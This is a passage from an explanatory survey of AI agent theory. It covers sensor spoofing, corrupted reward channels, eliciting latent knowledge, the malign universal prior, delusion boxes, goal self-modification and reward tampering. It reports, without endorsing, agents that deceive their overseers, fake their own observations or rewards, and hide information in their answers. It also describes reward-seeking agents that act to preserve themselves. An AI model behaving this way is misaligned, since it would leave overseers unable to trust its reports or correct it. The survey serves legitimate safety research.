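These guarantees can take a long time to matter. With 20 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, the regret bound is about 1,414√*T*, leaving out constants and logarithms. The guaranteed reward in this setting is at most 1 per episode, so regret cannot exceed *T*, and the bound is below *T* only after 2 million episodes. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm could have regret that grows only with √*T*.

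The bounds also give little protection against irreversible mistakes. A model assigns the same set of outcomes to an action in every round, however badly earlier rounds went. If a robot can fall down a shaft and earn nothing from then on, every true model must allow for a reward of zero from every action, so the bound still holds but guarantees only zero reward. Traps within an episode are less of a problem, because the next episode starts afresh.

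Some hypothesis classes are impossible to learn. For example, suppose there are infinitely many buttons, and under each hypothesis a different button is the only one that gives a reward. No strategy is guaranteed to find that button within any fixed time. Appel and Kosoy define a quantity that measures how much an agent may have to lose while its hypotheses remain hard to tell apart. They prove that if this quantity shrinks too slowly as the agent's forecasts improve, no algorithm can learn the class at a reasonable rate.

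### Worlds that respond to a policy

Murphy's knowledge of the agent's policy also lets infra-Bayesianism represent predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds a small prize. If a predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it has already put a large prize inside that box.

Diffractor and Vanessa treat each possible prediction as a separate world. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. Murphy picks the world that is worst for the agent, so he always picks one where the prediction is correct. Taking one box then yields the large prize and taking both yields only the small one, so the maximin choice is to take one.

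For a single game with known rules, this seems to build the answer into the problem, since the infinite reward serves only to rule out wrong predictions. The theory contributes more when an agent has to learn from repeated games what kind of predictor it faces. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) covers this case and includes a theorem that relates the learner's best policy to the best policy for the original problem under a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this condition excludes problems in which the reward depends on what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs.

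### An infra-Bayesian learner in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It handles only stateless problems, in which an action in one round doesn't change the situation in the next, with finitely many outcomes. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

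In the first comparison, the agent repeatedly pulled one of two levers, or arms. Arm 1 paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, and an adversary might control them. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull. At worst, it earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would pay, while an agent that always chooses arm 1 can earn 0.5 less.

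Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, so some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have chosen arm 2. Their agent doesn't learn here either, and would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards.

The second comparison tested learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for that too. The table shows the results for greedy agents, which always choose the arm that currently looks best:

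| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Exploring by Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. Its catastrophe rate was 64.5%, and its median regret was 595.2.

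When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the agent typically chose the worse arm 99 times. Once it had learned which arm gave the higher reward, it avoided that arm in case it was the trap, and so gave up the chance to find out that the world was safe.

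Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent switched at that point and earned the best possible average. But they had given it the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it had nothing to learn. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would also take one box.

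This agent is still far from the one the theory describes. It can't plan over several steps, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike the regret in Appel and Kosoy's bounds.

### The case for one broad prior

In the usual Bayesian procedure, as the Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) describes it, the agent chooses the decision with the lowest average loss under its posterior. Someone who prefers this procedure can respond to an incomplete model by broadening the prior.

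The experiment with the trap gives this view some support. Judging by its figures, a pull of the trapped arm loses about 9.6 in reward on average in a risky world, while avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 per pull in a safe one. Avoiding it is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that gave a risky world a prior probability of 5% would have been cautious as soon as it knew which arm gave more reward. The agent that did badly had a very bad prior of 1%, when the true probability was 99%.

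The amount an agent can lose by being cautious also grows with the number of decisions. Suppose an agent could take the bet from earlier 1,000 times. Declining every time gives up about 1,000 if the true probability is 0.5 each time, and saves about 800 if it is 0.4. An agent with a single prior can weigh these two cases, whereas an agent following the maximin rule considers only the second.

The main argument against a broad prior is that it fills gaps in the agent's knowledge with averages, and the agent then acts on those averages as if it had evidence for them. Suppose a bookmaker knows the answers to many questions and offers the agent only bets it will lose. The agent thinks each answer is equally likely, values every bet at +1, and loses 8 each time. A Bayesian could avoid this by treating the offer of a bet as evidence, but only if its hypotheses include such a bookmaker. The maximin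 agent with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 declines the bets without having to consider the bookmaker.

A broad prior therefore seems better when an agent makes many similar decisions, sees the result of each one and can recover from mistakes. The case for maximin is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible, or when someone else can study the agent and choose the situations it faces.

### AIXI's missing probability

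AIXI's standard definition already contains a form of maximin, which concerns the probability that goes missing when programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask how an agent should value actions when this happens. A common interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. They know of no strong argument for this, and propose to interpret it as ignorance. The agent then has a credal set that contains every way of distributing the missing probability among possible futures.

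Suppose an action leads to a future worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to one worth 5 with probability 0.2, leaving a probability of 0.2 unassigned. If the worst possible future is worth 0, the action's worst-case value is 7. Scaling the probabilities to sum to one would give 8.75 instead. Wyeth and Hutter prove that when rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst-case value is the same as AIXI's standard value. This is because the standard formula counts no reward after a program stops, and a future without reward is the worst that could happen.

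The ignorance reading also makes values easier to compute in some cases. For a broad class of utility functions, a program can approach the worst-case value from below, which isn't generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that a principled way of scaling up the probabilities might be better.

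The two readings can also recommend different actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses in each round between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but choosing 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. The first round's reward counts for a half, the second's for a quarter, and so on, so always choosing 1 is worth 1. If the end of the interaction is death, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the lowest reward the agent considers possible is 1, so even the worst future in the maximin agent's set gives 1 per round. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

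## Can an agent tell that its sensors are being deceived?

An agent that allows for gaps in its model may still trust its sensor readings. But its observation function, the rule that turns states of the world into readings, depends on physical parts that can change. If someone puts a photograph in front of a camera, it keeps sending pictures that no longer depend on what is in the room. A thief, a fault or the agent itself could cause such a change. In thought experiments about a delusion box, for example, the agent can rewrite its own observations.

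The agent can treat the condition of its sensors as one more latent variable. If *s* is the state of the room and *c* is the condition of the camera, the agent sees

$$o = f_c(s)$$

and has to infer both *s* and *c* from *o*. With an intact camera, *o* changes when a diamond disappears from the room. With a photograph in front of the lens, *o* stays the same.

### Worlds that look the same

Suppose two possible worlds, *w*₁ and *w*₂, give the same probability to every history of observations *h* under every policy π:

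$$P^{\pi}_{w_1}(h) = P^{\pi}_{w_2}(h)$$

The two worlds are then observationally equivalent. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so their ratio never changes:

$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid h)}{P(w_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}$$

An agent that starts out thinking *w*₁ is ten times as probable as *w*₂ will always think so, however much data or computing power it has, because their relative probability depends only on its prior.

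The condition is hard to meet because it has to hold for every policy. An agent that only watches the camera can't tell a real diamond from a photograph of one, but an agent that can also weigh the object can. A new sensor or action can therefore separate worlds that were equivalent before.

René Descartes imagined a famous extreme case in 1641, a demon that gave him false experiences of an outside world. In 1981 Hilary Putnam discussed a modern version, a brain in a vat whose nerves connect to a computer. Putnam argued that a brain that had always lived this way couldn't truly think that it was in a vat, because its word "vat" would refer to something in the computer's simulation, not to real vats. This argument is about meaning, and it doesn't give the brain an observation that would differ between the simulation and an ordinary world. It also doesn't apply to an agent that learned its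 words in the ordinary way before someone took over its camera.

### A vault with a spoofed camera

Suppose an agent guards a diamond and assigns a prior probability of 1% to a theft in which the thief spoofs the camera to show the diamond still in place. Assume that no other kind of theft is possible and that all sensors give normal readings when there is no theft. The camera then shows the diamond in place whether or not it has been stolen, so seeing that image leaves the probability of theft at 1%.

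The diamond also rests on a scale, which the thief could fake only half the time. If the scale gives a normal reading too, the probability of theft falls to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.5\%$$

The value of more scales depends on how the thief could fake them:

| Normal readings from | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| the camera alone | 1% |
| the camera and one scale | 0.5% |
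| the camera and ten scales that the thief must fake separately | 0.001% |
| the camera and ten scales that the thief can fake all at once or not at all | 0.5% |
| the camera and ten separate scales, with a 10% chance that the thief controls the whole network | 0.1% |

Adding sensors doesn't help if one act of deception can reach them all, so ten scales on one cable are no more useful than one. In the last row, even a thousand scales couldn't bring the probability much below 0.1%, because a thief who controls the network can fake them all. A single scale that nobody could fake would rule out the theft completely.

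Sensors can share a cause and still expose it if they respond to it differently. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers a landowner who earns carbon credits and might dry the soil before a measurement. This affects every sensor at once. If the true value is θ, the strength of the manipulation is *s*, and sensor *i* has a sensitivity of α_i, its average reading is

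$$\theta + \alpha_i s$$

Suppose the true value is 40 and the deceptive signal *s* is 5. Ignoring noise, two sensors with sensitivities to *s* of 1 and 3 read 45 and 55. An agent that knows the sensitivities can work out from the difference of 10 that *s* is 5, and then subtract its effect. If both sensors had a sensitivity of 1, they would both read 45, and the agent couldn't distinguish this from a true value of 45 with no deception.

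Agreement between sensors is weak evidence that they are accurate if a single cause could make them all wrong in the same way. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested methods for detecting false data from sensors that count pedestrians. When the false readings were consistent across the compromised sensors, every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities became much worse. All the methods were slow to detect a bias that grew over thirty days, because the bias in any single hour was smaller than the normal variation.

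The vault calculation also requires an estimate of how often the thief can fake the scale's reading, which may be hard to get. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) has an agent infer from alarms whether each sensor is under attack. The agent can measure how often an alarm sounds without an attack, but how often an attack sets off no alarm is harder to estimate because representative data on attacks are scarce.

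An agent can sometimes measure the tampering directly. In *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025), a system sends known bits through a channel at fixed positions and counts how many arrive changed. The vault's guard could do the same by placing a known weight on the scale. But this assumes the tamperer treats test readings like any others. A thief who recognised the test weights could leave those readings alone.

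### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent whose unreliable sensor is the one that delivers its reward. In each state *s* there is a true reward Ṙ(*s*) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where *C*_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads 1. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1.

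If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the agent can't learn what is truly rewarding. For any world, there is another in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to compensate, so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards. Suppose the robot sees a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. Perhaps both are accurate, or perhaps the true rewards are 0 and 0.4. Over 100 steps, its true rewards would be:

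| The robot spends its time | If the readings are accurate | If they are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| in the shower | 100 | 0 |
| baking cakes | 60 | 40 |
| half on each | 80 | 20 |

Each row adds up to 100, so whatever the robot gains in one world, it loses in the other. Compared with an agent that knows which world it is in, a robot that always chooses the shower or always bakes has a worst-case regret of 40. Splitting its time between the two reduces this to 20. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If there are no limits on the possible corruption, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

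Limiting the corruption may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also consider easy worlds with no traps, many rewarding states and only a few corrupt ones. Their agent tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best given its prior. But it has no evidence about which readings to trust. The same observations fit a world in which this state is corrupt and nearly worthless, while another state that looked bad has a true reward of 1. With 100 states open to corruption and at most two of them corrupt, the agent can lose an average of 0.99 per step.

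The difficulty is that each state provides evidence only about itself. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn in one state about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is any use. Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt, and a corrupt state can distort everything that the agent learns there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

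- The agent can learn about it from a state that is known to be safe, such as the laboratory.
- The agent can learn about it from more than 2*q* states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If one state may be corrupt, three sources are enough, because at least two of them must be correct. If three states may be corrupt, the agent needs seven sources.

The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent explores at random, which can take very long. If there are 10 states and 4 actions, and the best route to any state takes at most 5 steps on average, the bound on the expected learning time is about 21 billion steps. The limit *q* matters more, since it rules out a common cause that corrupts most of the states. Everitt and colleagues note that without such assumptions, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state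 is consistently corrupt.

Watching people doesn't automatically provide decoupled feedback. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent tries to learn which of two places a person prefers, but gets evidence in only one of them, where it always sees the person choose the action that favours that place. The person may prefer that place, or the agent's sensors may misreport the person's choices there, and both explanations fit everything the agent could observe. If the agent thinks misreporting is less likely, it stays there forever, even if the person wants it to be in the other place. The researchers expect stories and careful evaluations in a safe setting to work better, because these can describe places where the agent isn't.

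### Eliciting latent knowledge

Sometimes the people who rely on an AI system can't detect a deception that the system has already represented. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor uses recent video and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

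One such plan might let the diamond disappear and put a picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the picture in some form, since the video depends on it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report such facts. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable security system might find plans that defeat every camera, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it.

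The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in all those cases:

- A **direct translator** finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
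- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

A model that answers truthfully and a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those cases correctly. If the training labels contain people's mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the truthful model because it copies those mistakes.

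Christiano and colleagues consider a series of remedies and look for a counterexample to each:

| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person plans the tampering and labels the result | The planner knows of tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of |
| AI assistants improve people's understanding | People can label harder cases | Training such assistants may cost far more than training the predictor, so the predictor may still know more |
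| Penalise complicated reporters | The simulator needs a model of everything a person might believe | With a large enough predictor, translation is even more complicated |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can look up facts that the simulator has to infer | The inferences that training requires may be easy |
| Penalise reporters that use the predictor's later calculations | The predictor may work out that the diamond is gone before it works out the final picture | A robber may spoof the camera before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe is clear first |
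| Check that answers are consistent across cases | The simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | The reporter may learn to pass the checks |

ARC then held a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022). One idea used pairs of worlds in which the camera shows the same picture, but the diamond is safe in one and missing in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both and the direct translator doesn't, so trainers could reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could vary its answers by using that state as a source of random numbers. Another idea was to reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then hide information in its choice of words,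 or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

These counterexamples are cases that could conceivably arise, and ARC rejects a method if it fails in any of them. A method that fails this deliberately strict standard might still work on the networks people actually train, and the counterexamples don't show how likely that is.

### ELK in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches its best guess. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes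 during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

The developers are in the same position as an agent that faces two equivalent worlds. The honest agent and the simulator behave identically in training, so feedback on behaviour can't separate them. The result depends on which one the training process tends to find, and this tendency plays the role of a prior. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty from behavioural feedback, but it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect the network's internals and use them to select for the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem may be harder in practice.

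*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model to answer for evaluators of varying quality, then instructing it in use to answer as if for an ideal one. If the model generalises to the ideal evaluator, its answers might reveal knowledge that no real evaluator has. But people can't check those answers, so the model might only give the ones that a somewhat better human would accept.

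Experiments on language models show a related gap between detecting tampering and reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in a model's answer while the model was writing it. The words that followed became less predictable to all 19 models, but almost none of the models reported the tampering. When they mentioned something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when an earlier conversation had been tampered with, models mentioned it less than 1% of the time, though some could identify the tampering when asked.

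The second result is closer to ELK, since a correct answer to a direct question shows that the model can distinguish the altered text. Surprise alone is much weaker evidence, because an ordinary typo would also cause it. But asking the model sometimes works in these cases, whereas ELK concerns questions whose answers people can't check.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now aims to explain mechanistically how neural networks produce their outputs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that such an explanation could predict when a model will stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The plan requires that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding it through training, which he considers less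 likely than not. One of ARC's current projects is a contest to improve methods for estimating the outputs of networks with random weights, which is still far from explaining what a trained predictor represents about a diamond.

### Simulated observations under the universal prior

If only the prior can decide between equivalent worlds, the choice of prior matters a great deal. AIXI's universal prior favours worlds with short descriptions. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this could give substantial weight to worlds in which someone is producing the agent's observations on purpose. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

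1. Some very short programs describe universes with simple laws in which intelligent beings eventually evolve.
2. Some of these beings might work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior, and might want to influence them.
3. They could produce a sequence that matches such an agent's observations until an important decision, and then continue it in a way that misleads the agent.
4. A program that runs their universe and reads out this sequence is one of the agent's hypotheses. If it is shorter than the program for the real world, it gets more weight.

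*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of what could be at stake. People feed a predictor a series of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next bits, which a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. They then act on the prediction instead of waiting.

Suppose the beings' program is 20 bits shorter than the program for the real world. It then gets about a million times the weight, and the predictor forecasts whatever the beings want. The loss bound for Bayesian prediction still holds. When the real bits arrive, the predictor loses about 20 bits and drops the false hypothesis. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* makes a similar point about a computable version of the prior, whose prediction errors have a fixed limit. But this limit doesn't help if people have already acted on a single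 disastrous prediction.

One reply is that the predictor isn't making a mistake. If the universal prior is the right way to reason, and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then we should take that possibility seriously. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes this as his original view, which he has since partly given up. This reply works only if program length is a good guide to what is real, and program length depends on which universal machine runs the programs. Switching machines changes the lengths by a limited amount, but a change of 20 bits would be enough to reverse the result in the example.

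Another objection concerns computing power. To control a predictor, the beings would have to understand how it weighs its hypotheses, including the one that contains them. The universal prior is uncomputable, and the blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that the beings could understand it well enough to control it with less computing power than it takes to use it. One reply to the post is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. The beings need only a more efficient prediction method than the agent's. It is unclear whether they could find one, and the answer may depend on how the agent approximates the prior.

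Another comment on Wyeth's post suggests that the argument may be more about choice than belief. An agent could accept that it might be in a simulation and still refuse to do what the simulators want. If they could predict this refusal, they would have less reason to simulate the agent.

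## Why would an agent deceive its own sensors or rewrite its goal, and what stops it?

An agent may interfere with its own sensors. If it aims to receive a high reward or see a particular picture, it can do so by changing the signal. It may also be able to change the goal it uses to judge the signal. Whether it has a motive to do either depends on how it scores the futures it predicts.

### The delusion box

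Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a delusion box that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also gives the box a short program *d*. When the world produces an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*) instead. At first the program passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. The box stands for every way an agent could alter its own observations, from taping a picture to a lens to rewiring a reward sensor.

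Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all based on AIXI, that differ in what they try to maximise:

- **The reward-seeking agent** adds up its rewards. It programs the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, in every step. It can leave the rest of each observation alone, so it still sees the world accurately.
- **The goal-seeking agent** scores a point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step it takes. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes 10 steps, and the box can show the same result in 3. The fake success is then worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so the agent uses the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.
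- **The prediction-seeking agent** scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes the box send the same observation forever.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. A signal that it wrote itself tells it little about the world behind the box, so it won't use the box consistently.

These are arguments, not full proofs. The argument for the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows how its environment works, and Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest this agent may be the best suited to the real world, but most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn.

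For the reward-seeking agent, they also work out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and let *r̄* be its average reward if it acts honestly in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1 per step, since it earns 1 if the box is there. Acting honestly is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, even if a world without a box would always give the highest reward. The first value is larger when

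$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.8, the threshold is at most 1/1.2, or about 83%, and the agent may switch much earlier. For example, if honest work earns 0.8 whether or not there is a box, and reaching for a box that isn't there still earns 0.5, the agent uses the box as soon as *P* is above 60%. Higher rewards for honest work raise the threshold, but the agent can still pass it by exploring until it is almost certain that the box exists. The motive disappears only if honest work already earns the maximum.

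The box becomes more dangerous when the environment can alter the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a working box gets full reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It still sees the real world, so it can watch for threats. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for threats means receiving observations it may fail to predict.

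### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted for the rest of their lives, if none of those experiences were real. He thought most would refuse, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies this thought experiment to artificial agents. A reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, while an agent that values states of the world would not.

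The framing of the question affects people's answers. In an experiment published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay. So people who refuse to plug in may partly be attached to the life they already have, and their refusal doesn't show that they value reality above everything else.

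### Judging the future by the present goal

An agent that can rewrite its goal has an even simpler shortcut. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on which utility function it applies to the future. If *u*_t is its utility function at time *t*, *h*_k is the history up to step *k*, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, there are two obvious ways to score a plan:

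$$\text{future goal: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \qquad \text{present goal: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The present-goal agent also has to predict how it will behave after a change. Suppose the chess agent has ten games left and would win six of them. If it rewrote its goal, it would no longer care about winning, and let's say it would then lose every game. Without discounting, it would score its two options as follows:

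| How the agent scores a plan | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| By its present goal, assuming it will keep playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| By its present goal, allowing for how it will play after the change | 6 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues distinguish hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent has no preference about whether to do so, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that it would stop winning games if it changed it.

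"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do equally well by its original goal in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. The theorem shows that this requires the agent to judge by its present goal and foresee the effects of changing it. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, which a real agent would have to learn.

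*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), an early precedent, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

However, Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. Its utility function is typically the expected sum of its reward inputs, so it can score well by faking those inputs without changing its goal. Schmidhuber accepts a similar case. If the best way to earn reward were to repeat one pleasure-giving action as fast as possible, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

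Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) criticises reinforcement learning because maximising expected reward is not what people want from an agent. Dewey's observation-utility agents have no reward input. They predict entire histories of actions and observations and apply their own utility function to each one. This removes the motive to seize the reward source, but such an agent may still want false observations. If its utility function counts diamonds in camera images, a history full of fake diamonds gets a high score. The function could exclude images that follow certain actions, since it also takes actions into account, but the designers would have to identify every action that could produce a fake.

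### Hibbard's three variables

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that the agent first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. A picture over the lens would change the observations, but an agent with a good model would know that the diamond had not moved.

Hibbard's main example is a tiny world with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is true or false. In each step they change as follows:

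- *s* becomes true if exactly one of the old *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise. With a probability of 1%, it takes the opposite value instead.
- *r* takes the old value of *s*.
- *v* takes the old value of *r*.

The agent has two sensors, which normally show *s* and *v*. It can switch on a delusion box and make both sensors show whatever it chooses. Its goal is to guess the value of "the environment variable that is not observed". When the designers write this goal, the agent doesn't yet know what variables there are.

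It therefore spends a training period learning how the world works. Apart from the rare random changes, the two sensors usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so the agent needs a third to keep track of all seven steps. If it switches the box on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had happened. The agent concludes that the world has its own state, separate from what the sensors show. When training ends, the phrase "not observed" matches the third variable in its model, *r*, and the agent starts to pursue its goal.

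Since *r* always takes the previous value of *s*, an agent with honest sensors can guess it correctly every time. If the agent switches on the box, it can keep predicting from the last values it saw, but the random changes add up. After 100 steps, its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time, and eventually they would be no better than chance. False readings can't make up for this, because the goal isn't calculated from the readings. Hibbard proves that this agent never uses the box for deception.

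A goal about something the agent observes directly works in the same way. In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable it observes through its only sensor. It scores an average of 0.875 with an unaltered sensor and 0.5 if it leaves the box on. The agent could make the sensor match its prediction, but that wouldn't change the variable itself.

These are two worked examples, and Hibbard doesn't prove a result for a broad class of agents. There are also some more specific limits:

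- **The agent has to need its sensors.** If the world were deterministic and the agent had learned its rules and current state, it could predict everything without looking. The delusion box would still give it nothing, but it would no longer have a reason to keep its sensors honest.
- **The goal has to match something in the model.** If the agent's model had no unobserved variable, or had two, Hibbard's phrase wouldn't pick out anything definite. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" requires the agent to find both John Smith and health in a model it built itself.
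- **The model has to be accurate.** In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and dies trying to dry their hair. The person had no wish to deceive themselves.

Everitt and Hutter add that, in practice, it is hard to write a utility function over the model's states if the model is a neural network whose states nobody can interpret. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because people only have to show how satisfied they are.

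### Tampering with the reward function

In reinforcement learning, a reward function is usually a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can raise this number by changing the program or by feeding it false information. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) separate these two problems using a simple grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area.

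In the first version, the reward in each step is

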